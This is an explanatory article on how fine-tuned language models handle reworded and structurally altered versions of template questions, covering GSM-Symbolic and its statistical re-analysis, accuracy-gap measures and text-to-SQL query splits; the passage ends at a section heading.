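# How fine-tuned language models handle reworded and structurally new versions of the questions they were trained on

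## Question templates, rewording and structural change

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples of a particular task. The examples often come from a fixed pattern with blanks in it. A model trained this way can answer nearly every new question that fits the pattern and still fail when the question is reworded, one of its rules changes, or it asks for something that takes a little more work. Researchers have found this failure in database queries, logic puzzles, school mathematics and safety training, and they use overlapping terms for different versions of it. Most of these terms can be defined with one simple question: "Ana has 5 apples and buys 3 more. How many does she have?"

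### How a model is trained to answer

A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. In pretraining, developers adjust it on varied material, using billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model has almost certainly been trained on many arithmetic problems about apples. So when a fine-tuned model fails at a task, the base model may have been able to do it.

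Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model on pairs of a question $x$ and a reference answer $y^*$. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss as the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ over the training pairs, so no other question contributes to it. Here $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer. If the model assigns "8" a probability of 0.5, the loss on Ana's question is about 0.69, and at 0.99 it is about 0.01.

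In reinforcement learning (RL), as used here, the model produces its own answers and a program scores them, say 1 for "8" and 0 for anything else. Training then raises the expected score. This works only if the model is sometimes right. Lin and colleagues' base models struggled to earn any reward from a cold start, so the team first gave them ten steps of SFT.

Chain-of-thought supervision is SFT on written reasoning as well as the final answer, such as "Ana starts with 5, she buys 3, 5 + 3 = 8, so the answer is 8." Lin and colleagues sampled these solutions from another model and threw away the ones that ended in a wrong answer. A template makes the reasoning steps easier to produce.

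### Templates, instances and why there are so many of them

A question template is a fixed text or problem pattern with slots, and filling the slots gives an instance. Ana's question is an instance of "{NAME} has {A} apples and buys {B} more; how many has {PRONOUN}?", and the answer is always {A} + {B}. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller example, in which a cook peels a certain number of shrimps per minute and sautés a certain number at a time, and the question is how long a given total will take her. The template lists the permitted names, foods and numbers, requires the total to divide evenly by both batch sizes, and includes a worked solution with the same slots. A program can therefore generate the question, the reasoning and the answer together.

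"Template" also has a narrower meaning. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a prompt template is a function that turns one data record into an instruction and an expected response. Applying five such templates to one record gives five wordings of the same problem.

A held-out template, meaning one with no instances in the training data, can be a rewording or a structural change. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), a model learned to explain certificates (formal records of what a verification program has established) from three of the four templates in each category and was tested on the fourth, which was mostly a new wording of familiar content. Mondorf and colleagues also divided their data by template, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, but their templates come from different word problems, so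 a held-out one can require a different calculation. Fine-tuning still raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the test templates from 69.3% to 83.0%, after training on the hardest third of a sample of questions it had previously got wrong. *Facts in Stats* (2025) makes a finer distinction, counting a pairing of template and fact as new if that fact never appeared in that template during training.

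Templates are popular largely because they are cheap to use. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, point out that human-annotated sets are small and expensive, while questions written by a language model may contain invented facts and need checking. A rule-based generator runs on an ordinary computer and can produce any number of questions along with their answers. One of the generators Kabra and colleagues use creates a small fictional society and produces questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, offer more than 100 generators, each with an automatic checker. The checkers make these generators particularly suitable for RL, which has to score every answer the model tries.

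When a model trained on a mixture of unrelated problems does well on something new, it is hard to tell which part of the mixture was responsible. *OMEGA* (2025) therefore restricts training to a single template, so that the model learns one well-defined strategy and the experimenters know which strategy it is.

Computed answers are not always correct, however, and a faulty scorer can hide a model's failure or record one that didn't happen. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited the Reasoning Gym generators and confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 tasks, including a scorer that gave full marks to any non-empty answer. Their own collection competes with Reasoning Gym, and they say the comparison is lopsided, but a defect like that scorer's is a matter of fact.

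Training on templates can also improve a model's answers to questions that don't follow them. Kabra and colleagues applied RL to models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using only data about invented worlds, and scores rose on all five of their benchmarks of realistic questions. SFT on worked solutions from the same kind of data raised scores on the synthetic task, but the gains did not transfer to the realistic questions.

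### Changing the apple question

The table takes Ana's question through the changes that experimenters make at test time.

| Question | Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 5 apples and buys 3 more; how many has she? | Starting point | 8 |
| Ana has 12 apples and buys 7 more; how many has she? | New numbers: another instance of the same template | 19 (changes) |
| Ana bought 3 apples today. She already owned 5. What is her total now? | New phrasing: rewording | 8 (stays the same) |
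| In this question the digit 3 stands for four. Ana has 5 apples and buys 3 more; how many has she? | New convention in the prompt: changed rule | 9 (changes) |
| Ana has 5 apples, buys 3 more and gives 2 to Ben; how many has she? | Extra step: structural change | 6 (changes) |
| Ana has 5 apples and buys 3 more; what percentage of her apples did she just buy? | Addition combined with percentages: structural change | 37.5 (changes) |
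| Ana has 5 apples and buys some more. She now has twice as many as Ben, who has 3 fewer than she has. How many has she? | Different method: structural change | 6 (changes) |

New numbers change the answer and nothing else, so they don't count as any of the three kinds of change. They are what the model trained on. (Numbers outside the training range are a murkier case, and Lin and colleagues class them as an increase in difficulty.)

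Rewording a question should not change its correct answer, so it is the easiest kind of change to score. If a model answered the original question correctly and gives a different answer to the reworded version, the new answer is wrong.

With a changed rule, the arithmetic is still one addition, but the model has to apply the convention given in the first sentence. A model that ignores that sentence will answer 8, which is correct for the old question, so this mistake is unusually informative about how the model went wrong. Some changed rules alter only the form of the answer. If a puzzle renames the command "up" as "1", the correct moves stay the same, but "up" is written as "1".

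The structural changes alter the problem. Giving two apples to Ben adds a subtraction. The percentage question requires first finding the total of 8 and then using a skill that the original template did not require. The last question omits the number of apples Ana buys, so adding the given numbers no longer works. If she ends with $x$ apples, then $x = 2(x - 3)$, which gives $x = 6$. The 5 is almost irrelevant, and a model that adds the two numerals in the question will again output 8.

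The amount of text changed in a question is a poor guide to whether the change is a rewording or a structural one. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, give a problem in which Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives 3 to Mary. The final question asks how many pens Jack has now. Moving the facts about who had what into that question leaves the answer at 5. Replacing "Jack" with "Mary" in the final question changes only one word but turns the subtraction into an addition. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, wrote two variants of each competition problem they used, a "simple" one that the original method still solves and a "hard" one that it does not. They kept the edits as small as they could and made sure that both variants had different answers from the original.

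Other researchers classify the changes differently. *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (2022) sorts them by whether they alter the equation or its result. This is simple, but it puts a change to a number in the same class as a change of operation. Stojanovski and colleagues distinguish stylistic settings, such as variable names and framing, from structural ones, such as proof depth, and from settings for size. The division in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) is closest to the one in the table. They represent each problem as a graph of arithmetic operations, then write it as a story about a zoo or a school. A new story over the same graph tests one kind of generalisation, and a graph with more operations than any in training tests another. Changing the question about Ana's apples to one about a school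 hiring teachers would be a new story in this sense. It goes a bit further than a rewording because the nouns change as well as the phrasing, but the calculation stays the same.

### The accuracy gap

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new instances drawn in the same way as the training questions. The generalisation gap is in-distribution accuracy minus accuracy on the changed questions. Suppose a model trained on the apple template answers 196 of 200 new instances correctly (98%), but only 142 of the same 200 after they are reworded (71%). The gap is 27 percentage points. A much smaller gap could be due to chance, and the discussion of GSM-Symbolic introduces statistical tests for this. The certificate explainer mentioned earlier scored 90.0% for soundness on familiar templates and 82.4% on held-out ones, a gap of 7.6 points overall and up to 11 points in some categories.

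Papers report the gap in different units. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, give relative declines. One of their agents fell from 95.8% to 61.8%, a drop of 34.0 percentage points, which they list as 35.5%. The two figures are close because the agent started near 100%. A fall from 40% to 20% would be a relative decline of 50% but a drop of 20 percentage points.

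A gap after a structural change is also harder to interpret than one after a rewording, because the new problem may be harder for anyone. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems that Huang and colleagues used, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. Some of that drop is due to ordinary difficulty. The team inspected 20 of the model's errors by hand and attributed about 40% of them to memorisation, such as applying the old technique without checking that it still fitted. The sample is small, but it suggests that the raw gap overstates the effect of memorisation.

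### What to ask of each experiment, and two ways to read a failure

Three questions make the experiments comparable. What did training hold fixed? What did the test change? And what, if anything, narrowed the gap?

Kim and colleagues studied small language models fine-tuned by RL to carry out household errands in a text-based simulation. The training instructions had a fixed form, such as "put a book in sidetable", with slots for the object and the place. The test reworded 226 such instructions in 29 ways, giving 6,554 paraphrases that left the errands unchanged. Synonyms, such as "novel" for "book", caused most of the drop in performance. A small add-on program recovered some of the lost performance by replacing the unfamiliar word with the label of an object the agent had already seen. With it, and without retraining, the agent that had fallen to 61.8% recovered to 77.4%.

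A failure of this sort has two possible explanations. The model may never have learned the skill, relying instead on a shortcut, such as "add the two numbers", that gives the right answer on every instance of the template but can fail when the question changes. Or the model may have learned the skill but apply it only when the wording is familiar.

Patel and colleagues deleted the final question from arithmetic word problems, leaving only the story. The best of their models still produced the expected answer for 64.4% of the problems in one collection and 77.7% in another, compared with 82.2% and 88.7% when the question was included. A model that does this well without the question is probably relying on patterns in the stories. These models were small by present standards, and the result is only weak evidence of how often large pretrained models do the same.

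The results for the household agents suggest the opposite. Given the full list of object labels, the seven-billion-parameter agents matched a synonym to the right object nearly 80% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. But on errands worded with synonyms, they typically succeeded less than 20% of the time, and often found the object but left it where it was. The agents could match the synonyms but did not use that ability on the errands. Training tied to particular wording can't fully explain this, since a larger model with no fine-tuning on the errands also dropped, from 80.7% to 63.8%. Kim and colleagues partly blame the agents' limited view, because an agent that has found a book cannot be sure that the next drawer doesn't contain something labelled "novel".

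The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model lacks the skill, rephrasing the same easy questions will not teach it, and the model needs training that shows the steps or includes harder problems. If the skill is tied to the wording, varied phrasing may be enough. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because a wrong answer counts the same whatever caused it. Distinguishing them requires a test that scores the skill separately from instruction-following, which Lin and colleagues built for the puzzle game Sokoban and a card game.

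## Measuring the gap with GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations, and it became a common test of language models' mathematical ability. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that score well on GSM8K still do so when the names and numbers change. They turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates and generated 50 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 questions. For example, Ana's 5 and 3 apples might become 12 and 7. The method of solution stays the same, so a model that can really solve the original should lose little or no accuracy on the new versions.

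Nearly all of the 25 models were general-purpose, and the newest were from 2024. The team fine-tuned only one model, in a side experiment, but other researchers have since used the same templates for fine-tuning. The dispute over the 2024 results shows that a gap is easy to misread.

### The 2024 results

Each prompt contained eight solved problems followed by the question. The team arranged the instances in 50 sets of 100, with one instance of every template in each set, so each model had 50 scores to compare with its single score on the original problems. Google's open model Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the sets, with more than 12 points between its best and worst set. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini went from 88% to an average of 82.1%, with a spread of about 15 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same on both, with 95% on the originals and an average of 94.9%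 on the sets. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was high compared with the model's own 50 set scores.

Changing the names in a problem lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. This fits Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that some of the original problems had leaked into the models' training data. A memorised answer is still correct when Ana becomes Sophie, but not when her 5 apples become 12. However, the same pattern would appear if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

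GSM-Symbolic also tests structural changes. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model has to calculate the price of a 60-minute call. A harder version adds a clause with a third rate after 25 minutes, and the hardest version also adds a second clause with a 25% discount on bills over $10. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 64.8% on templates with one extra clause and 44.8% on templates with two. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 95.4% and 94.0%, slightly better than its 92.7% without the extra clauses.

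Irrelevant details caused the largest drops. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average, both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted five from his total. On problems with additions like this, Phi-3-mini scored 18.0%, compared with 85% on the originals, and o1-preview scored 77.4%. The team hypothesised that current models could not reason logically and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. The drops caused by irrelevant details are decent evidence for part of this hypothesis, but o1-preview's results on problems with extra clauses are hard to reconcile with it.

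Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 examples, generated from 50 templates with one extra clause each, and tested it on other templates. Its accuracy rose slightly on held-out templates with one extra clause and fell on those with two. They took this as a sign that more training data will not improve reasoning, but one small model is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The training data also averaged 200 versions of each problem, and a wider range of problems might have worked better.

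### Fifty instances are not fifty questions

The team used a one-sample t-test to check whether drops like the one from 87% to 79.1% could be due to chance. The test compares the 50 set scores with the original score, which it treats as exact, and the drops were significant for most of the models they checked. But the original score comes from only 100 answers. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13 / 100}$, or about 3.4 percentage points, so another 100 problems of the same difficulty could easily have given 84% or 90%. Generating more instances does not reduce this uncertainty.

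The 5,000 instances also provide much less information than 5,000 separate questions would, because the 50 instances of each template test the same skills. If one template involves a discount and the model cannot calculate discounts, it will fail all 50 instances, but the experimenter will have found only one weakness.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, and their results show how strong this effect is. Their largest model, gemma-2-27b-it, answered 87.6% of the variants correctly. For 56 of the 100 templates, it was either right on the original and all 50 variants or wrong on all of them. If its answers had been independent, the chance of 51 correct answers in a row would have been about 0.1%, and there would probably have been no such templates.

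Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If $k$ templates have $m$ instances each, and answers to instances of the same template have correlation $\rho$, the data are worth roughly

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 100 templates, 50 instances each and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers are worth about 196.

The spread between sets is also less striking than it looks. If Gemma2-9B had an independent 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which is more than the 3.0 points observed.

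Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov raised a related objection in 2025, arguing for a test that treats both scores as uncertain. In a reply added to their own paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under that test's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that chance should not determine whether a system that understands a problem solves it. If the system solves the original, it should also solve every version in which only the names differ, which Gemma2-9B failed to do.

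This is a reasonable standard of reliability, and the model failed it. But a model can be unreliable across instances without doing worse on new instances than on the published ones. Only doing worse on the new ones would suggest that it had memorised the published problems, and the t-test was supposed to establish that it did worse.

### The re-analysis

Długosz and colleagues tested 20 of the original 25 models, all open and with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models and one that they couldn't get to run. Their statistical model gives every template its own level of difficulty:

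$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, and $V$ is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The random effect $u_t$ is higher for templates that are easy for the language model and lower for those that are hard. The coefficient $\beta_1$ therefore shows whether variants are harder than originals from the same template. To estimate the uncertainty in $\beta_1$, the team drew 100 templates at random with replacement from the set of 100 and refitted the statistical model, repeating this 2,000 times. They resampled whole templates because instances of the same template are not independent.

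Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop when tested individually, meaning that a difference that large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. But with 20 tests at that threshold, one false alarm is expected even if there are no real effects. Długosz and colleagues therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants, remained significant. The p-value for the next strongest result, from Phi-3.5-mini, rose from 0.013 to 0.250.

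This doesn't show that the other models had no drop, because with only 100 originals, a real loss of five points is hard to detect in any single model. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average across all 20. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so the 19 drops aren't separate confirmations. If those originals happened to be a little easier than their variants, nearly all the scores would fall together. Most likely, there was a small general drop, whose cause is unsettled, and a large one in phi-2.

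Some of the reported drops may also have been mistakes. The largest in 2024 was Gemma-7b's, from 50% to 25.6%, but in the rerun its score only fell from 48.0% to 47.7%. In the 2024 results, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same variant score, as do the models in each of four other pairs, which looks like an error in the data. Długosz and colleagues don't raise this possibility. They attribute the differences between the two sets of results mainly to changes in the model files and small details of the prompts.

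They did find one likely cause of the general drop: the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. To measure number size, they added the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question. Ana's question scores $\log 5 + \log 3 \approx 1.2$, and with 50 and 30 apples it would score about 3.2. With the original prompt, a higher total was associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight models that had shown a significant drop. Once they accounted for number size in the statistical model, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight.

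Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic errors as an explanation for the drop and dismissed them. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference grows because a solution usually contains several equations. If a solution has four equations and errors occur independently, the chance that all four are right is 95.7% at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. The gap of over two points compares with a total drop of 3.4 points for this model in the rerun. Arithmetic is a much less convincing explanation for the drops after structural changes, where weaker models lost 30 points or more with numbers of similar size.

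### The same model with other prompts

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models the same questions with four other prompts. One reworded the eight worked solutions, and another divided them into sections headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two replaced the solutions with short Python programs, one plain and one structured, so the model only had to write the program and a computer did the arithmetic. The table gives accuracy on the originals and then on the variants for three of the models.

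| Worked solutions in the prompt | phi-2 | Mathstral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 60.0 → 39.7 | 82.0 → 75.1 | 55.0 → 47.4 |
| Reworded | 45.0 → 37.0 | 73.0 → 68.7 | 21.0 → 16.6 |
| With section headings | 63.0 → 46.0 | 78.0 → 77.7 | 16.0 → 13.2 |
| Plain Python | 63.0 → 66.6 | 75.0 → 78.9 | 48.0 → 55.1 |
| Structured Python | 66.0 → 63.8 | 78.0 → 79.6 | 49.0 → 49.9 |

Phi-2's 20-point drop disappeared when a computer did the calculations. The model could evidently set up most of the problems whose variants it had failed, so its errors were largely arithmetic.

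Mathstral had extra training in mathematics, and how its score changed on the variants depended on the prompt. With the usual worked solutions, its score fell by 6.9 points, a drop that was statistically significant before correction. With section headings it fell by 0.3 points, and with Python it rose. An experimenter who had used only the worked solutions could have concluded that the training had taught Mathstral to repeat familiar solutions. Długosz and colleagues lean towards this explanation for that prompt because they found no other, but they concede that the model may just be very sensitive to format.

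Llama-3-8B's gap also shrank with the reworded solutions and the section headings, but only because its accuracy collapsed on both kinds of question. It often returned an empty answer.

For five of the eight models, none of the four new prompts produced a significant drop. All of these models are small by today's standards, and Długosz and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for leading models.

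### Average accuracy, worst wording and whole families

Average accuracy doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The table gives invented scores for three models that each answer five problems in four wordings, numbered 1 to 4. Wording 4, for example, might always put the question before the facts. The four versions of a problem form a family.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
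| Problem 1 | all correct | fails wording 1 | fails wording 4 |
| Problem 2 | all correct | fails wording 2 | fails wording 4 |
| Problem 3 | all correct | fails wording 3 | fails wording 4 |
| Problem 4 | all correct | fails wording 4 | fails wording 4 |
| Problem 5 | fails all four | all correct | all correct |
| **Average accuracy** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Accuracy on worst wording** | 80% | 80% | 20% |
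| **Families with no errors** | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Model A cannot solve problem 5 in any wording. Model C fails on wording 4, which can be seen in its accuracy on the worst wording. Model B has no weak wording, but it is unreliable, and only the whole-family rate separates it from Model A. To improve, Model A needs to learn how to solve problem 5, while Model C might only need training examples in wording 4.

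Researchers also use other summaries, such as the variance between wordings, or LiMem, a memorisation score that is high when a model solves many puzzles but fails slightly altered versions of them.

The whole-family rate falls as families get larger. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer every question correctly in 81% of families of four but only 44% of families of sixteen. Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of questions per family and the same number of attempts.

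### Leading models in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, contains 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. For example, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each family consists of a first question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

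The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in a single attempt. On whole families, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, and Faisal reports that it was right on 97.8% of single attempts. The weakest of the 18 completed 18.6% of the families.

Astra's two scores together show that its errors clustered in a small number of families, which it got wrong repeatedly. If the errors had been scattered at random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families, but Astra did so in 92.4%. Its results resemble Model A's in the invented table more than Model B's.

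But it got most of those families right some of the time. All five leading models scored 100% on a looser measure that requires only one success in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues therefore describe the shortfall as a lack of reliability rather than ability. This is probably right for most of the questions, but when the answer is a small number, one success in four could be a lucky guess.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. This is partly because 316 of the exam's 544 questions (58%) include an image, but extra reasoning time also helped much less with visual tasks than with text.

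These results are not evidence about fine-tuning on templates, because the models were general-purpose systems that had not been fine-tuned on the exam's families, and the team wrote new questions and kept 432 of them private. The results also aren't typical of easy questions, because the team kept a first question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. People found the questions fairly easy but not trivial. According to Faisal, four human raters averaged 90.8% on the first questions in a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models' accuracy on the exam as a whole. The exam shows that even the best models, without any narrow training, are still not fully reliable across closely related questions.

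### Searching for the hardest instances

Four versions of a question, or even 50, are a small sample of what a template can produce. If a model fails only on rare combinations of names and numbers, a random sample may miss those combinations. Mondorf and colleagues therefore search for the instances most likely to cause failure, using a method they call logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS).

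The method first needs a measure of difficulty. For a given template, they collect 200 of the model's correct solutions to other instances. Then they compare its solution to a new instance with this collection. They make the comparison inside the network, where each piece of text corresponds to a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They average the hidden states over the whole solution, about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers, to get a vector $h$. The difficulty of the instance is its Mahalanobis distance from the correct solutions, which they calculate as

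$$(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector of the correct solutions and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. A departure counts for less if correct solutions also differ a lot in that direction, and for more if they hardly differ at all.

Mondorf and colleagues tested the measure on 100,000 instances each from GSM-Symbolic, a set of finance problems and a set of engineering problems. When they compared a wrong answer by Llama-3.1-8B with a right one, the wrong answer had the greater distance 80% of the time on GSM-Symbolic, 74% on finance and 78% on engineering. Guessing would give 50%. Perplexity, a common measure of how improbable a text is under the model, did no better than guessing. Distance also increased with the severity of the error. In the examples the team examined, solutions at medium distances mostly contained small arithmetic slips, while those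 at large distances often departed from the correct method.

The search then changes one slot of the template at a time, such as the name or one of the numbers. It removes most candidates using an estimate of difficulty that takes little compute, ranks the rest by the full distance, and carries the hardest into the next round. Every candidate satisfies the template's conditions, so the solution method never changes. The resulting instances caused drops up to five times as large as randomly chosen ones.

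A drop found this way is closer to a worst case than to an average. It shows that failures exist and what they look like, but not how often a user would meet them. It is also specific to one model, because the distance depends on that model's own solutions, so LPDS may test two models on different questions. Some of the failures may be arithmetic errors, as they were for phi-2, because the search can pick awkward numbers within the template's limits.

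### Controls for a fair test

The changed questions should be as difficult as the originals, apart from the change under study. GSM-Symbolic shows that a set of variants can end up with larger numbers even when its makers try to keep the ranges close. An experimenter can match the size of the numbers in the two sets, or include number size in the statistical model as Długosz and colleagues did. A structural change usually makes a problem harder by design, so the two sets can't be matched for difficulty. The best substitute is to give both sets to a comparable model that was not trained on the template and measure how much its accuracy falls.

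Paraphrases must keep the meaning of the original question, but a language model may change it when rewording. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) generates fictional research projects with data files and asks questions about the data in a stiff template style. Three language models then reword the questions to sound more like a scientist's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 49.2% of the template versions correctly, compared with 48.0%, 43.0% and 39.1% of the versions reworded by each of the three models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.7% on the template versions and 27.8% on its lowest-scoring set of paraphrases, a gap of 16 points. With another paraphraser, the gap was 2 points.

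One of their examples shows how this can happen. The template question selects data where the pH is 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0. The paraphrase selects data where the acidity "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0". If the files also contain measurements at pH 4.5, the correct answer may have changed, and a model that reads the paraphrase literally would then be marked wrong. Bentham and Srikumar found that quality varied so much between the paraphrasing models that they did not average the scores, and they checked a sample of the paraphrases by hand. Without a check like this, a gap after rewording could be caused by faulty paraphrases.

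Running the same test before fine-tuning shows how much of the gap already existed. Suppose the earlier model, which scored 98% on new apple questions and 71% on reworded ones, had scored 80% and 65% before fine-tuning. The gap would have grown from 15 points to 27, so fine-tuning would account for 12 of the 27 points. The model would also have improved on both kinds of question, by 18 points on the familiar kind and 6 on the reworded kind. Reporting only the final gap would hide that improvement and make the training look harmful. The comparison is less reliable when a score is close to 0% or 100%, because the score has little room to move.

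Finally, the experimenter needs to check whether test questions have leaked into the training data. A leak can create a gap by raising the score on the original questions without changing the model's ability to handle new ones. If a model has memorised the answers to 10 of 100 originals that it could not otherwise solve, its gap will be 10 points larger than it should be. The surest check is to search the training data for the test questions, but few developers publish their pretraining data. It also helps to keep the questions private, as DeepMind did, or to generate new ones for each test. GSM-Symbolic no longer offers much protection, because its templates and instances are public and a newer model may have trained on them. Experimenters who generate their own fine-tuning data can at least compare it with their test set and remove any question or template that appears in both.

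## Database questions whose query pattern was never trained

Most databases accept queries only in a formal language, usually SQL. A text-to-SQL model translates an English question into a query, so that people who don't know SQL can use the database. For example, if a student asks "What courses does Professor Smith teach?", the model might output:

`SELECT name FROM courses WHERE teacher = 'Smith'`

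The database runs this query and returns a list of courses. Replacing "Smith" with a slot turns the query into a template. "Which classes does Jones give?" needs the same template with another name in the slot, even though the English is different. A question about Smith's Friday courses needs a different template because its query has a second condition.

### Splitting by question and splitting by query

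Until 2018, researchers usually divided their data by question. No pair of question and query appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same query template could, with different names and wording. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) called this a question split and pointed out that it mostly tests rewording. A model that can list Smith's courses and the courses that meet on Fridays should also be able to list Smith's Friday courses, but a question split may never test this.

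They also proposed a query split. A program replaces the names and values in every query with variables and groups queries that are then identical into one template. It assigns each template, with all its questions, to the training, development or test set. Every test question therefore needs a template that does not appear in the training set.

The choice of split matters because many datasets repeat the same queries. The team's own dataset, Advising, has 4,570 questions about university courses but only 211 distinct queries, or about 22 questions per query. Under a question split, nearly every test question needs a query that the model has already trained on.

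### A baseline that can only fill slots

To show how far a model could get without writing any new queries, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built one that was incapable of it. It works as follows:

1. A program replaces the names and values in the training queries with slots and stores the resulting templates.
2. A small neural network reads the question and labels each word, either as irrelevant to the query or as the filler for a particular slot.
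3. Another small network, using the first one's internal state at both ends of the question, picks one of the stored templates.
4. The labelled words go into the template's slots.

For the question about Professor Smith, the system only has to pick the right template from its store and label "Smith" as the teacher. The store usually contains the right template on a question split but never does on a query split, so the system scores 0% on a query split however well it has learned to choose templates.

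The table compares this baseline with a network that writes the query piece by piece and can copy names from the question. On every dataset, the copying network had the highest or tied for the highest question-split score among the five more flexible networks. Accuracies are percentages. The baseline's query-split score is 0 on every dataset.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Slot-filling baseline, question split | Copying network, question split | Copying network, query split |
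|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| IMDB | 1.5 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| Yelp | 1.2 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

The baseline beat the copying network by 10 points on Advising and was within 7 points of it on Restaurants, ATIS and Scholar. A good score on those question splits is therefore no evidence that a model can compose a query. The last three datasets have little more than one question per query, so their question splits are already close to query splits. The baseline fails on both kinds of split there.

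New queries aren't always hard. The copying network scored 74% on Academic's query split, perhaps because its questions are so regular. Each begins "return me", followed by the desired field and sometimes a few conditions.

The copying network failed in different ways on different datasets. On Advising's query split, 675 of its 705 outputs (96%) reproduced a query that belonged to another question. On ATIS, only 68 of 347 outputs did. The network more often wrote something that matched no existing query, and it got 111 questions right.

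The size of the gap also depends on the query language. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained another group's system to translate ATIS and GeoQuery questions into logical formulas instead of SQL, the type of split made little difference. The formulas follow the English more closely than SQL does. For example, "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share one SQL query but have different formulas. The team thinks this closeness encourages a model to learn how the parts combine. But it also means a held-out formula may be only a rewording of a trained one, which would make the test easier.

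A high score on a repetitive dataset is easy to misread. More than half of the queries in WikiSQL, a collection of about 80,000 questions, follow the same simple pattern of selecting one column where another has a given value. In *LLMSQL* (2025), which uses an updated version of the collection, several small fine-tuned models scored above 90%, including one with a billion parameters.

Choosing from known templates may still be good enough for many users. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026), the most common 13% of templates covered 90% of more than 20,000 queries. But those queries were generated from database designs, and real users may ask more unusual questions.

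### GrailQA and its three levels

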